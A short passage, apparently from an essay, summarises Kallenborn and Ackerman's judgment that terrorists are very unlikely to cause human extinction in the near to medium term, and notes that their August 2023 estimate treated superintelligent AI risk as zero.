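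Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term". Their main reason is that the ambitions of terrorists with such aims have always far exceeded their abilities, which the history since Aum supports. The estimate therefore holds only as long as that gap remains. They also published in August 2023, when they could treat the immediate risk from superintelligent AI as zero because nobody had built one.
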